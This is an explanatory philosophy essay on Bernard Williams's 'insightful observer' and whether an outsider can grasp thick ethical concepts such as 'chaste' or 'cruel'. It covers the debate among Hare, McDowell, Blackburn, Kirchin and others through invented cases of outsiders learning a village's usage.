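# Whether an outside observer can master another community's thick ethical concepts

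## What are thick ethical concepts, and who is Williams's observer?

A thick ethical concept combines substantial description with evaluation. Cruelty, courage, generosity and chastity are standard examples. Someone who calls an act cruel tells the listener a good deal about what happened and also condemns it. Thin concepts, such as good, wrong and ought, evaluate while describing very little. The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave thick concepts their name in 1985, and philosophers have since discussed them in arguments over whether facts and values can be separated.

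Some thick concepts are more or less common to all communities. Others, such as chastity, have a point only within a particular way of living. An outsider who neither lives that way nor wants to may still learn to follow how the locals use the word. Whether he has then mastered their concept depends on what counts as mastery and on how thick concepts work.

### Thick words and thin ones

If a friend says that what Martin did last night was bad, the listener learns the friend's verdict and almost nothing about what Martin did. If the friend says it was selfish, the listener also learns that Martin put himself ahead of other people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* points out, not just any bad act can count as selfish. Likewise, a generous act has to involve giving something of one's own, and a courageous one has to involve some risk. Thick concepts, which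 both evaluate and describe, also exist outside morality, such as "gullible" for how people form beliefs and "gaudy" for how things look.

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Williams (1985) identified thick concepts by two features. First, the world guides their application. People who have acquired such a concept can apply it rightly or wrongly, and they can agree, often spontaneously, on whether it fits a new situation. Second, the concepts guide action. When one applies, it often gives somebody a reason to act, though other reasons may outweigh it. His examples include treachery, brutality, lies and gratitude.

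Infidelity, the example in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge and Reflection*, shows how a thick concept combines evaluation with dependence on the facts. To accuse a man of infidelity is to evaluate what he did and, characteristically, to offer reasons for acting, perhaps for his wife to leave him. But the accuser must withdraw the charge if the man turns out not to have broken any relevant agreement. The facts can constrain the word in this way even when people disagree about marginal cases. Two people who quarrel over whether a silence amounted to a lie will argue about who knew what and who had a right to know, and Williams thinks such disputes can help to show how far the facts control the word.

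On his account, thin concepts have only the second mark. "Right" gives reasons for acting, but nothing in the world guides its application as broken agreements guide the application of "infidelity". This is the weaker half of his distinction, because moral realists, who hold that there are moral facts whatever anyone thinks about them, will say that the world guides "right" as well. In 1987 the philosopher Samuel Scheffler raised a different difficulty, that words such as "just", "impartial", "autonomy" and "consent" are hard to classify as either thick or thin. Williams later agreed that thickness comes in degrees and that an important class of concepts lies in between. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* replies on his behalf that thick and thin concepts may still differ in kind, just as belief and disbelief are different states even though each comes in degrees and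 suspended judgement lies between them.

The exact border matters little for the question about outsiders, since "chaste" counts as thick wherever one draws it. Philosophers also disagree about whether the evaluation is part of what "chaste" means or only something speakers regularly convey by using the word, and this dispute does matter later. Saying that the *use* of a thick concept involves an evaluation is compatible with either view.

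### Where the label comes from

In 1952, before the terms "thin" and "thick" were in use, the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare separated "primarily" from "secondarily" evaluative words, and his examples largely match what people now call thin and thick words. He later asked whether a word's description or its evaluation would survive a change in usage. Ebenezer Scrooge could use "generous" as a sneer and everyone would understand him, but if he began to use it for selfish acts, they would say he had the word wrong. "Right" works the other way, because a speaker who used it to condemn would baffle people more than one who applied it to unexpected acts. So for Hare, a thick word is tied more firmly to its description than to its evaluation. Much of the later argument depends on whether he was correct.

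The word "thick" has a different origin. Gilbert Ryle, another Oxford philosopher, wrote about "thick description" in the late 1960s, and the American anthropologist Clifford Geertz made the phrase famous. Geertz (1973), in *The Interpretation of Cultures*, retells Ryle's example. Two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids, one because of a twitch and the other to signal to a friend. A third boy then parodies the wink to amuse his friends, and may rehearse at home in front of a mirror. A camera would record the same movement every time. A thin description covers only that movement, while a thick description identifies it as a wink, a parody of a wink, or practice for a parody.

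Geertz thought the task of anthropology was thick description, and he gave an example from his field notes. In the highlands of central Morocco in 1912, robbers from a rebel Berber tribe attacked a Jewish trader called Cohen and killed two of his visitors. Under a local trade pact, Cohen could claim an indemnity worth several times the goods he had lost. He rode out with a friendly sheikh, seized the robbers' herds, negotiated, and came home with some of their best sheep. The French officers at the fort, who had formally abolished the pact, did not believe his account. They took him for a spy, jailed him and kept the sheep. An observer had to know the pact to recognize the sheep as an indemnity.

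Thick description does not require the describer to evaluate anything. A wink is neither good nor bad, and Geertz can report that the sheep were an indemnity without judging whether the pact was fair. Williams's thick concepts also make sense only against a background of local understanding, but they evaluate as well as describe. The meaning of "thin" changed even more. Ryle's thin description reports only bodily movement, whereas Williams's thin concept is almost entirely evaluative.

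It is less certain than short histories suggest that Williams borrowed the term directly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy states his debt to Geertz as fact, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says only that he "seems" to have drawn on the earlier notion. He did know Ryle's late work on thinking, the source of the winking boys, because he reviewed a volume of those papers in "Ryle Remembered" for the London Review of Books. In any case, he shared the anthropologist's interest in how societies differ. He held that a society that conducts its ethical life in very general terms is a different sort of society from one that relies on more specific ones, and he complained that moral philosophers had overlooked this difference by mostly studying "good" and "ought".

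### The observer

Williams introduced his observer while arguing against Hare's view that a thick concept amounts to a neutral description with a recommendation attached, so that in principle one could detach the description and use it alone. Williams replied that such a description need not exist, because how people apply a concept to new cases depends on the interest that the concept serves. He argued that we should not assume we could see how they would apply it if we did not share the outlook that gives the concept its point.

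Williams immediately limits that thought, which at full strength would exclude every outsider. He says an insightful observer can come to understand and anticipate the use of a concept without sharing its users' values. To do this, the observer must grasp the concept's evaluative point in imagination, which means seeing what concern gives these people a reason to sort things as they do. He cannot stand entirely outside their interests and treat the word as an odd device for dividing up neutral features of the world.

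An observer who meets the condition can report the insiders' practice, anticipate it, and even join in their discussions of whether the word applies. But he "may not be ultimately identified" with its use, and in that sense the concept may not really be his. Williams compares this with the cases of religious concepts and witchcraft. An anthropologist may know exactly whom the villagers will call a witch, and on what grounds, without ever calling anyone a witch himself. The comparison is a little loose, as Williams's later remarks show. Beliefs about magic make claims about causes, which the anthropologist may think false, but someone who declines to use an ethical word need not think the insiders are wrong about any such fact.

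Williams calls the observer "insightful" and "sympathetic", and in a note "nonidentified". Sympathy here means imaginative understanding and does not imply agreement. In the same note, he concludes from the observer's existence that it must be possible to understand a statement that one is unwilling to make.

Queloz and Krishnan's *Williams's Debt to Wittgenstein* traces Williams's interest in thick concepts and their point to Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose later philosophy tied the meaning of words to the activities in which people use them. Williams acknowledged part of this debt. He wrote that the idea that one might be unable to pick up an evaluative concept without sharing its interest was basically Wittgensteinian, and that he had first heard it from the philosophers Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch in a seminar in the 1950s. John McDowell had since given the idea its best-known form. According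 to Williams, McDowell allowed for an observer who understands a concept without sharing it but drew no consequences from this possibility, whereas Williams drew several. He imagined the observer studying a society that never reflects on its own concepts, and used this case to ask whether the society's members have ethical knowledge.

### What "mastering" a concept can mean

Ruth, an invented observer, does not think chastity is a virtue. She regards sexual restraint as a matter of taste, like getting up early. She spends some years in a town where people use "chaste" in earnest, and she pays attention to how they apply it.

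Ruth may learn to predict when the townspeople will call someone chaste. They use the word for both the nun and the faithful wife, so it cannot mean abstinent. They don't use it for a bachelor who has abstained only because nobody would have him. Then a widow starts writing tender letters to a married neighbour, whom she never touches. Ruth expects people to stop calling the widow chaste, and they do. This kind of success is tracking, and it has to extend to new cases, because a list of past verdicts would be enough for the old ones.

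Ruth's ability to track the community's use of a concept does not settle how she does it. She might be working from rules of the kind Geertz complained about. Some anthropologists of his day, following Ward Goodenough, hoped to write down systematic rules by which a stranger could pass for a native. Their critics then had to ask whether the rules reflected what the natives thought or merely simulated it, with equivalent results.

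Or she might understand why the townspeople sort things as they do. Perhaps they group the nun with the wife, and not with the bachelor, because they think of desire as something to govern for the sake of a vow, a marriage or God, and admire those who manage it. Someone who understands this can see what the nun and the wife have in common, and why the letters count although nothing happened. Ruth does not have to feel the admiration, but she has to be able to imagine what it would be like to care. Someone who knew only the record of verdicts would find the grouping arbitrary, however well he had learned it.

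Ruth does not take the further step of using the word in her own voice. She can tell a friend at home that the widow is no longer "what they call chaste". Williams gives that phrase some weight, since an observer who uses it intelligently shows that he follows the insiders' use even though he cannot speak as they do. If Ruth said flatly that the widow was not chaste, her friend would normally hear a reproach, and Ruth has none to make. People who object to a thick word on such grounds typically avoid it. Williams later described an outsider who speaks the local language well but cannot put a local judgement into his own language, because it has no such concept. Ruth's language does have the word "chaste", but she holds back because she does not share the concerns behind it.

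Nobody disputes that Ruth lacks this last ability, since the example is built that way and she would have to change her mind about chastity to gain it. Hare and Williams also agree that an outsider can learn to predict how the word will be applied. The dispute is over understanding the concept's point. Hare thought an outsider could do without this understanding, by noticing resemblances between old cases and new ones and extending the word accordingly. A stronger Wittgensteinian view, which Williams heard from Foot and Murdoch, is that nobody can pick up the concept without sharing the interest behind it. On that view, Ruth either understands less than she seems to or values chastity more than she admits. Williams's account of the observer requires both views to be wrong, since it holds that he must imagine that interest but need not share it.

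## Could an outsider learn a thick concept from neutral facts alone?

Hare believed that an outsider could learn a thick concept from neutral facts alone, because he took a word's descriptive meaning to be a rule for applying it. People who want to make sense to one another when they call rooms tidy have to keep using the word for rooms of the same kind, as they do with "red". Approval usually goes along with "tidy", but people can follow the rule without approving. So, on his account, a man who sees no point in tidiness can learn what tidy rooms are like and predict which ones his wife will call tidy, without sharing her approval.

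An outsider does seem able to learn some words from neutral facts alone. Simon Blackburn, a British philosopher whose early view was close to Hare's, imagined a group of slim teenagers who find fat people disgusting and say "fat" with a sneer. Anyone can tell whom they will sneer at by looking at people's size. Kirchin (2017), in *Thick Evaluation*, grants that this picture is attractive, partly because it explains how one description can carry opposite attitudes. "Industrious" is normally praise, but a supervisor may say it with regret about a student who works so hard that she gets lost in the details. Kirchin also warns against assuming that "kind" and "cruel" work the same way as "fat". The neutral word "fat" existed before the sneer, but nobody has shown that there is a neutral word for what "cruel" describes.

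Hare conceded that we rarely have such a word, but he thought we could make one. If someone says "chaste" in a certain tone of voice, or puts it in scare quotes, the word no longer expresses approval. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the resulting concept "des-chaste", which is purely descriptive and applies to exactly the same people. A critic may object that nobody could reach "des-chaste" this way without already understanding "chaste". The encyclopedia answers on Hare's behalf that there might be another way to learn it, without ever meeting the insiders. But scare quotes cannot show that there is another way. When Ruth speaks of "what they call chaste", her phrase covers the right people only because it means whoever the townspeople would call chaste, and it does not help her predict who that will be.

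### McDowell's outsider

In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), published four years before Williams introduced his observer, McDowell imagines an outsider who wants to know which actions a reasonably cohesive community will count as examples of one of its virtues. The outsider does not share the insiders' admiration for these actions, which McDowell accepts as possible. But he also proceeds "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration", which makes him much stranger than Williams's observer. If Hare is right, he should succeed anyway, because the feature that the insiders respond to is there for anyone to see, and their admiration is only how they respond to it.

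McDowell thinks this implausible. In its shortest form his argument runs:

1. If a thick concept consists of a neutral description that fixes its extension, with an evaluation attached, then an outsider could master the extension without making any sense of the evaluation.
2. For at least some thick concepts, no outsider could do this, even in principle.
3. Therefore at least some thick concepts do not consist of such a description with an evaluation attached.

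Mastering the extension here means following insiders' use of the word without a mistake. The outsider need not explain why the word applies, and Kirchin argues that asking for this too would be unfair to Hare.

McDowell wanted to use his claim about the outsider to refute non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes rather than representing how things are, as ordinary beliefs do. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, shows that McDowell needs two further premises. The first is that people apply at least some moral words consistently, by standards that make an application right or wrong, and are not merely "sounding off". The second is that a non-cognitivist can explain this consistency only by finding a natural kind of thing that the word picks out every time. If an outsider cannot master one of these consistently used words, then the word picks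 out no such kind, and non-cognitivism fails. A non-cognitivist can therefore accept everything McDowell says about the outsider but deny that consistency needs a natural kind.

### Fitting a rule to "cruel"

The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that no outsider could learn a thick concept from neutral facts alone. McDowell supports this claim mainly by asking whether the opposite is at all plausible, so it helps to consider an example of an outsider trying.

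Victor, another invented figure, moves to a village to find out when people there call an act cruel. Suffering doesn't bother him, and he isn't curious about why it bothers others. He writes down what people do and what the villagers call it. In the first month they call three acts cruel: a boy pulls the legs off a beetle, a carter flogs a lame horse, and a farmer locks a servant out in the snow. Victor compares these with acts that nobody called cruel and adopts the rule that an act is cruel if it causes pain to a creature that cannot prevent it.

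Then the bonesetter sets a girl's broken arm while her father holds her down. This is cruel by Victor's rule, but the villagers say it isn't, so Victor adds an exception for pain that spares the creature worse pain later.

The exception works for a while. An aunt refuses chocolate to a small niece who badly wants it, and people call her cruel until they learn that she is worried about the child's teeth. A week later the niece comes in crying over hurt feelings, and the aunt refuses again for the same reason. Victor expects no complaint, because toothache is worse than an afternoon of tears, but this time the villagers say the refusal was cruel. Kirchin uses a chocolate case much like this one to argue that the verdict may keep switching for as long as one adds new facts.

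In the spring some youths get an old man with dementia to dance for them in the square. He enjoys it and nobody feels pain, yet the villagers call it cruel, so both the original rule and its exception were wrong. Victor adds a clause about making a fool of someone who doesn't realize it. At a wedding that summer the man's grandchildren put a paper hat on him and get him to dance, everyone laughs, and nobody objects.

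A villager would not find these cases hard, because she can see that the youths despise the old man and that his grandchildren love him. Victor could perhaps have written that down too. Kirchin notes that people on both sides rarely say whether a neutral description may include people's intentions or only the movements of their limbs. Even if intentions are allowed, contempt is not what the description was missing, because the boy felt none for the beetle.

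"Needless suffering" seems a better rule and would cover most of the list, but "needless" is not neutral. The carter needed to get to market, so to call the flogging needless, one has to think that the horse's pain mattered more than his being late. Victor has made no attempt to understand this sort of judgement. Croom makes the same point about courage in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*. If courage is strength and determination in the face of conflict, then a man who steels himself to slap every crying baby in a hospital room so that he can read in peace counts as courageous. Requiring an appropriate kind of determination would exclude him, but it would also put an evaluation back into the rule.

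These failures do not prove that Victor could never succeed. He can revise his rule after every surprise, and Kirchin asks what justifies the claim that the surprises will never end. If there were five ways of being cruel, or 20,005, an outsider could eventually list them all. The task would be impossible in principle only if there were infinitely many, and the only support for that is more cases like the chocolate, which persuade people who already doubt that a neutral rule exists. Kirchin concludes that the argument, as its defenders usually present it, begs the question.

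Kirchin does offer a more modest version of the argument. Suppose Victor's list is complete. He could not know this, since the next case might not fit it, just as earlier ones did not, and if he is at all bright he will lose confidence in it. Ordinary speakers apply "cruel" to unfamiliar cases without this unease. If they had learned only a neutral pattern, they would be in Victor's position and their confidence would be hard to explain. Kirchin admits that this argument is not decisive, and it is probably weaker than he allows. People speak their own language grammatically and with complete confidence, even though they cannot state its rules, and Hare could say that they follow a neutral pattern for "cruel" in the same way.

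### Shapelessness

Those who think Victor's list must stay incomplete usually appeal to shapelessness, the thesis that the things an evaluative word covers have no unifying similarity that one can state in non-evaluative terms. On this view, the acts on Victor's list are all cruel, but no neutral feature unites them.

The thesis is about more than meaning. "Water" does not mean "H2O", and people talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew any chemistry, yet the two expressions pick out the same stuff. A chemist could track a foreign word for water without knowing what the locals use it for. If "cruel" had a hidden neutral counterpart of this kind, an outsider might discover it by investigation, and McDowell's claim about outsiders would be false even if no dictionary mentioned it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the real conclusion of his argument is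 therefore that no such counterpart exists.

Some evidence suggests that thick concepts are shapeless, meaning that the things they cover share no pattern that can be stated in neutral terms. Philosophers have a poor record of stating in neutral terms what thick words cover, and it is hard to say what the many ways of being cruel have in common without relying on one's understanding of "cruel". Shapelessness would explain this record. It would also explain why an outsider fails to learn a thick concept from neutral facts alone, but this will not persuade Hare, who does not think the outsider fails.

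Blackburn drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the fact that people are natural creatures. When they judge two things differently, some natural difference must have caused it. A word is also easier to teach if its examples share a recognizable neutral feature, so we should expect most words to have one. He thought that "cruel" and "courageous" did, but that "funny" and "gross" did not. Blomberg counters with an argument by Jonathan Dancy, who pointed to connectionist models, networks that learn from examples without using explicit rules. These models suggest that a natural creature could master a shapeless concept, so shapelessness need not make the insiders' abilities mysterious. But the same models are also a problem for McDowell, because if a network could learn "cruel" from a record of verdicts, it would have succeeded at Victor's task.

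Thin concepts can be shapeless too. The chocolate case works just as well with "good" as with "kind", since the aunt's refusal may go from bad to good and back again as we add facts. Hare's allies can therefore reply that "kind" might be shapeless only because "good" is one of its parts, in which case its shapelessness would not show that it has no parts.

### Two parts without a neutral equivalent

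If McDowell's argument works, some thick concepts have no neutral description that applies to exactly the same things. Separability does not obviously require such a description. It is only the view that a thick concept has a descriptive part and an evaluative part, and the evaluative part may help determine what the concept applies to.

A concept can have separable parts and still have no neutral equivalent, as "weed" shows. A weed is roughly a plant that somebody does not want where it is growing. The concept divides into "plant" and "unwanted", yet no botanical description covers all weeds and nothing else. A botanist who ignored what gardeners want would do as badly with "weed" as Victor does with "cruel", but that failure would not show that the concept has no parts. So the outsider's failure refutes separability only if separability entails a neutral equivalent, and several philosophers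 have proposed analyses on which it does not.

Stephan Burton's 1992 analysis is the simplest. On his view, to call an act selfish is to say that it is bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of giving oneself priority over others. The particular instance matters because someone who takes a benefit for himself when two other people could each have had as much may not be selfish, but it may be different if seven people lose out. An outsider who knows only that selfish acts involve putting oneself first will not know where to draw the line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what settles which instances count. If one must already understand "selfish" to tell, the analysis is circular.

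Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka (2009) worked out a fuller version. On their account, to call a distribution just is to say that it is good and that it has certain properties, as a distribution, that make any distribution with them good. The word's meaning does not specify these properties. Egalitarians think the important property is equality, and others think it is proportion to merit. Both sides mean the same thing by "just", so they really disagree. If each side's word meant its own complete description plus approval, they would not be contradicting each other. An outsider who has learned that the word concerns distributions still cannot predict its use without knowing which properties the insiders think make a distribution good.

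For many virtues, Elstein and Hurka include an evaluation in the description itself. Integrity, on their account, involves sticking to a significantly good goal despite distractions and temptations. A woman who devotes herself to her beer-mat collection when she could be helping to prevent the rise of Nazism is persistent, but nobody would credit her with integrity for it. Their analysis of courage requires that the agent accept harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods greater than the harm. Croom's man in the hospital clearly does not meet this requirement, so his case counts only against a description of courage that lacks such an evaluation, not against their analysis.

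Kirchin objects that Elstein and Hurka leave the difficult part of their analysis unspecified, as the letters X, Y and Z. He expects any analysis with one or two fixed places for "good" to fail on new cases, much as a neutral rule does. He may be right, but McDowell's example of the outsider cannot establish this, because Elstein and Hurka already agree that the outsider would fail.

### Attitudes that help to fix the extension

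In 1992 the American non-cognitivist Allan Gibbard invented a tribe called the Kumi, who use the word "gopa". When the Kumi see an act they know to be the killing of an outsider in the face of danger, they conclude that it is gopa, and then conclude, "Let us glory in this act!" Croom takes the example to describe two stages, in which the Kumi first notice the facts and then respond to them. Someone who found such killings repulsive could apparently learn to notice the same facts without ever responding as the Kumi do.

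But Gibbard invented the word "gopa", so it applies to whatever he says it does. Suppose that a Kumi warrior swims a flooded river, at great risk, to smother a sleeping infant on the other side. This fits the neutral description of gopa. If the Kumi withhold the word because they see nothing to glory in, then what counts as gopa depends partly on their attitude, and an outsider has to know what they find glorious. If they apply the word anyway, the description is enough for him. Gibbard's example shows that a word could be learned from a neutral description alone, but it leaves open whether "cruel" is such a word. Gibbard didn't think that thick words in general were so simple. He analysed "lewd" partly in terms of whether a particular feeling of censure is warranted, and Blomberg reports that Gibbard found McDowell's claim about the outsider plausible.

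Blackburn also accepted the claim, at least for some words, and argued that it is compatible with non-cognitivism. He thought people can use a word consistently without applying it to things of a single natural kind, as long as it worries them when they react differently to two cases and can't find a difference between them. This standard is looser than Hare's because it allows people to react the same way to things with no neutral feature in common, but it still gives them something to argue about when their verdicts conflict.

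In 2013 Blackburn gave the example of "pig-headed", which has two dimensions. The first is being firm, or slow to change one's mind when others press. The second is being firmer than one should be, and people can disagree about whether the same firmness is admirable or pig-headed. Blackburn thinks the two dimensions are clearly distinct, although nobody can say who is pig-headed without making an evaluation or "piggy-backing on an evaluation that one does not share". Williams's observer does something very close to this piggy-backing.

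Pekka Väyrynen explains the failure of neutral paraphrases differently, arguing that many thick words are sensitive to context. How offensive a remark must be to count as rude may vary from one setting to another, and "generous" may concern money in one conversation and time in the next. Similarly, the standard for "tall" is different for jockeys and basketball players, yet nobody concludes that "tall" is an evaluative word. Victor was looking for one rule to cover the sickroom, the nursery and the village square. If the standard for cruelty shifts between them, he would have failed even if each place had a neutral standard.

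This weakens the inference from failed paraphrases to shapelessness. It may not help Victor much, though, because he has to know how the standard will shift in places he has not seen. For "tall", he only needs to find out what people are comparing. But the standard for "cruel" might shift with what the villagers care about in each place, and then he would still need to understand their concerns to apply the word.

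### Hare's hard-bitten man

Hare answered the argument directly in 1997, and his answer clarifies which outsiders are at issue. He imagined a hard-bitten person who recognizes the qualities that people call kind but does not esteem them himself. Then a new person appears whose qualities are very similar but not quite the same. Hare saw no difficulty in predicting that others would esteem the newcomer too and call him kind. The hard-bitten person can make this prediction without sharing their esteem, as long as he is confident that they will feel it.

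Blomberg objects that this assumes what Hare has to prove, namely that the qualities in question are purely descriptive and that the new case resembles the old ones in a neutral way. He also points out that neither McDowell nor Williams says that one must esteem kindness to predict how the word will be used. He puts the burden of proof on Hare, who has to find a neutral description for every thick concept, while his opponents need only one concept that lacks one. Still, Blomberg thinks both sides rely on intuitions about an imaginary case, and that neither has given the other much reason to change its mind.

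The hard-bitten man probably would succeed. But he has lived among people who value kindness, and he knows what they esteem and how they are likely to feel about someone new. He is much more like Ruth than Victor, so his success is weak evidence about an outsider who has never tried to understand what the insiders care about. McDowell's argument excludes only this kind of outsider, and only from complete mastery. Victor's crude first rule would have been right about a great many floggings, and the argument doesn't establish how accurate a better rule could be.

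The argument does not count against Ruth if she can make sense of the townspeople's admiration without coming to share it. Blomberg doubts that McDowell's side has justified this distinction. He says no one has clearly explained how grasping an evaluative point in imagination differs from accepting the evaluation while still being more than knowing a neutral equivalent. Without such an explanation, he thinks Hare had some excuse for supposing that his opponents require an outsider to share the insiders' values.

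## Must the outsider share the insiders' values, or is imagining them enough

Ruth can imagine why the townspeople admire chastity without admiring it herself. Blomberg wanted an explanation of this kind of imagining. Part of the difficulty comes from the idea that Williams credited to Foot and Murdoch, which can mean two quite different things.

### Two ways to share an interest

In the note that Kirchin quotes, Williams says that someone who does not share a concept's "evaluative interest" may be unable to learn it. Queloz and Krishnan identify the class where he heard this as "Analysis in Moral Philosophy", which Murdoch and Foot taught with Basil Mitchell in the early summer of 1954, because it is the only class Murdoch's teaching record shows her giving with Foot in those years. The idea rests on Wittgenstein's view that a use of language normally has a point, but would lose it if people's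 interests or the world they live in were different enough.

On a strict reading, the note means that an outsider must hold the concept sincerely and share the evaluations insiders make with it. An anthropologist who doesn't condemn what the villagers condemn will then fail to see where their word applies. Kirchin thinks this is perhaps the natural reading. But the note could also mean that the outsider has to share some wider concern that the concept expresses. On the strict reading, Ruth cannot understand "chaste" until she thinks better of the nun for her restraint. On the wider reading, it may be enough that Ruth cares about keeping faith with people and not being ruled by her appetites, even if she thinks it silly to look for either in someone's love life.

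The main text of Williams's book suggests that he meant the wider reading. The strict reading requires sharing the insiders' values, so it would rule out his observer, who does not share them and only has to avoid standing "quite outside" the insiders' interests.

If outsiders had to share the insiders' values, they could not understand a great many people, including neighbours and relatives whose evaluations differ from their own. The requirement still appeals to anyone who thinks that thick concepts are shapeless. If only a human concern unites the things that "chaste" covers, an outsider without that concern seems to have nothing to go by. Hare had no such problem, since his outsider could record the facts first and decide afterwards whether to approve. Those who side with McDowell have to show that an outsider can understand the concept well enough by starting from a wider concern.

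### TABOO and SCHMABOO

Kirchin answers that an outsider has to appreciate the point of a concept, and that one can do this without sincerely holding the concept. In the easier of his two examples, an anthropologist already has the concept TABOO. For her, calling something taboo means that it is not only impermissible but also breaks a serious norm, is beyond the pale, and will have significant consequences. She meets a group whose word seems to work like hers, except that they apply it to different foods, games and sexual orientations. After a while she concludes that they have the same concept and apply it differently. Their verdicts may still sometimes surprise her, but she understands them because she too has an interest in marking some conduct as seriously out of bounds.

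The anthropologist also has to decide how deep the difference goes. If she and a colleague in her department disagree about a few taboos, they merely apply the same concept differently. The group she is studying differs from her more systematically, so Kirchin is willing to say that they have a different conception of the same concept. Other people might have a different concept altogether. Kirchin doubts that anyone can state exact criteria for telling these cases apart, and suspects that the anthropologist will have to judge them one at a time.

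Kirchin's harder example is SCHMABOO, which is like TABOO except that it does not apply after dark, it covers only the activities of physically disabled people, and the penalty for breaking it is death. The anthropologist first takes the word to mean "taboo", then finds that it covers things she didn't expect and has limits that make little sense to her. Kirchin thinks she can still work it out by starting from concepts she already has, such as TABOO, BLAME, LIMIT and REASONABLE, and noticing where the new one differs from them. He calls this "a short stretch" from the easier case.

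The anthropologist shares these people's general interest in marking things as beyond the pale, but that doesn't seem to be enough. It explains why they have a word of this kind, but not why nightfall should bring an exemption. She could learn the exemption as a bare rule, but then she would know it only as Victor would, by the clock. Kirchin gives no reason for the exemption, so suppose these people believe their ancestors watch the village by day and sleep at night. If the anthropologist knows this, she may guess that the exemption lapses on the one night of the year when the villagers light fires to keep the ancestors awake. Someone going only by the clock would get that night wrong. So she has to appreciate the particular concern behind SCHMABOO, and the general interest she shares is only a starting point.

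"Evaluative point" also has two meanings in Kirchin's book. It can mean the reason people have a concept, or the attitude a speaker conveys by using it on one occasion. The townspeople may always have the same reasons for calling people chaste, but one of them may say it with pity about a widow of twenty-five. Ruth needs to recognize the pity without concluding that the word has changed its meaning. This is a problem for the strict reading, which requires her to hold the insiders' evaluation sincerely, because the insiders do not always convey the same one.

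### Does interpretation require agreement?

A more general argument for the strict reading comes from the philosophy of language. The American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who starts with no knowledge of a people's language. She can observe which sentences they accept and in what circumstances. But what they accept depends on both what their words mean and what they believe, and she knows neither. If a man utters a certain sentence whenever a rabbit runs past, she can take it to mean "there's a rabbit" only if she assumes that he is right about what is in front of him. So she has to assume that speakers are mostly right, and she can judge this only by her own view of the world. If her translation makes most of their beliefs false, she has probably mistranslated them.

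Susan Hurley applied this argument to ethics. Anthropologists often claim to understand an ethical outlook that they believe is largely false. Hurley held that this claim is incoherent, because understanding such an outlook requires believing that it is largely true. Gopal Sreenivasan defended the anthropologists in "Understanding Alien Morals" (2001). He imagined a language with many thick words alien to the interpreter, and argued that nobody could interpret it in the way the argument requires.

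A Davidsonian interpreter gives the meaning of a foreign sentence by matching it with a sentence of her own. If she has no thick word that fits, she must use a description, and the match will be exact only if some description in her language covers the same things as the foreign word. According to Kirchin, Sreenivasan thinks that Hurley and Davidson are committed to the view that every thick concept has a non-evaluative equivalent, a view McDowell attacked. Kirchin agrees with Sreenivasan that one can understand an outlook without accepting it, but thinks Sreenivasan is wrong about Hurley and Davidson.

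One reason to think so is that an interpreter can adopt the foreign word, so she needs no neutral equivalent. English speakers adopted "taboo" this way after Captain James Cook wrote it down in Tonga in 1777. But this seems to support Hurley's view, because an interpreter who adopts the word and treats its users as mostly right will end up using it as they do.

Ruth's case suggests where the argument goes wrong. She treats the townspeople as mostly right about whom to call chaste, and she could not have learned the word otherwise, but she does not accept that chastity deserves admiration. Hurley could object that this splits the concept into a neutral part and an evaluation. But Ruth judges who is chaste by imagining what the townspeople care about, while keeping that separate from what she cares about herself. She has no neutral description of chaste people that she could use instead.

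Davidson's argument also concerns people's beliefs as a whole. Ruth agrees with the townspeople about who is married to whom, what the widow wrote, and whether it is wrong to steal. With so much in common, she can reject one of their concepts and still understand them. Hurley needs the stronger premise that people have to agree within ethics, and it is not obvious why agreement about everything else would not be enough. Still, some overlap in concerns seems necessary. If the anthropologist found nothing in her own life that resembled what these people cared about, she would have little reason to think that their word evaluated anything.

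### The ethnographic stance

Williams later described in more detail what the observer does. Queloz (2024), in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*, connects these remarks with Williams's internalism about reasons, the view that a person has a reason to do something only if he could reach it by sound deliberation from motivations he already has. To work out somebody else's reasons, one therefore has to deliberate from that person's motivations, as a good adviser does when he says "If I were you". The ethnographic stance is Williams's name for the ability to do this for people whose values one does not share. In his introduction to the 1990 French edition of his book, republished as Williams (2021), he called the possibility of this stance "a basic datum for moral philosophy".

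An ethnographer can come to think like the people he studies. He can make their judgements, go through their deliberations himself, and improvise proper responses to situations he has never met. Williams says that such a person has internalized their reasons, but that this does not make them his own. His identification with them is temporary and "as it were, feigned", so it does not affect how he runs his own life. Queloz compares him to an actor who takes on the rage of Menelaus, the king whose wife Helen left him for Troy. But the ethnographer has to know more than the actor, who can rely on a script.

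Queloz also explains why this takes more explicit knowledge than the insiders need. A person's motivations usually affect what he notices and what he counts as a reason without his thinking about them. Queloz compares them to the eyes, which make sight possible but do not appear in the visual field. When a townswoman hears about the widow's letters, she thinks that the widow is betraying the man's wife. She does not think about the attachment to marriage vows that leads her to see the letters this way. Ruth has no such attachment, and the letters at first seem harmless to her, so she has to learn what the townspeople care about and reason from it deliberately. This depends on knowing a great deal about the people concerned, and Williams denied that it involved any telepathy.

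This gives Blomberg at least part of the explanation he wanted. The townswoman's concern shapes how the letters look to her without her thinking about it. Ruth has a picture of that concern, and she can reason from it for a while and then stop. She has more than a neutral equivalent, because she can apply the picture to new cases. If she hears that the widow has secretly visited the neighbour, she knows to ask whether he was ill and whether his wife knew. But she has not accepted the concern. If a married man wrote tender letters to Ruth, she might leave them unanswered for his wife's sake, but she would not think that answering made her any less pure.

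The difference may not last, because after enough years of thinking as the townspeople do, Ruth may find that such letters shock her before she has worked anything out. There need not be a single moment when she stops imagining the concern and starts having it. But most people can tell whether someone is awake or asleep without knowing exactly when he dozed off, and answering Blomberg's question does not require a sharper distinction than that.

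### What the imagining involves

Kirchin mentions imagination, pretence and role-play as states of mind that an anthropologist will use, and leaves the differences between them to the philosophy of mind. But those differences affect what Ruth can learn. She can suppose, for the sake of argument, that a marriage vow binds people before God, and draw conclusions from that. This takes no feeling, but she learns only what follows from her assumptions. She can also pretend for an evening to be one of the townspeople, talk as they would, and notice what she is inclined to say next. Pretending may bring out things she has picked up without ever listing them.

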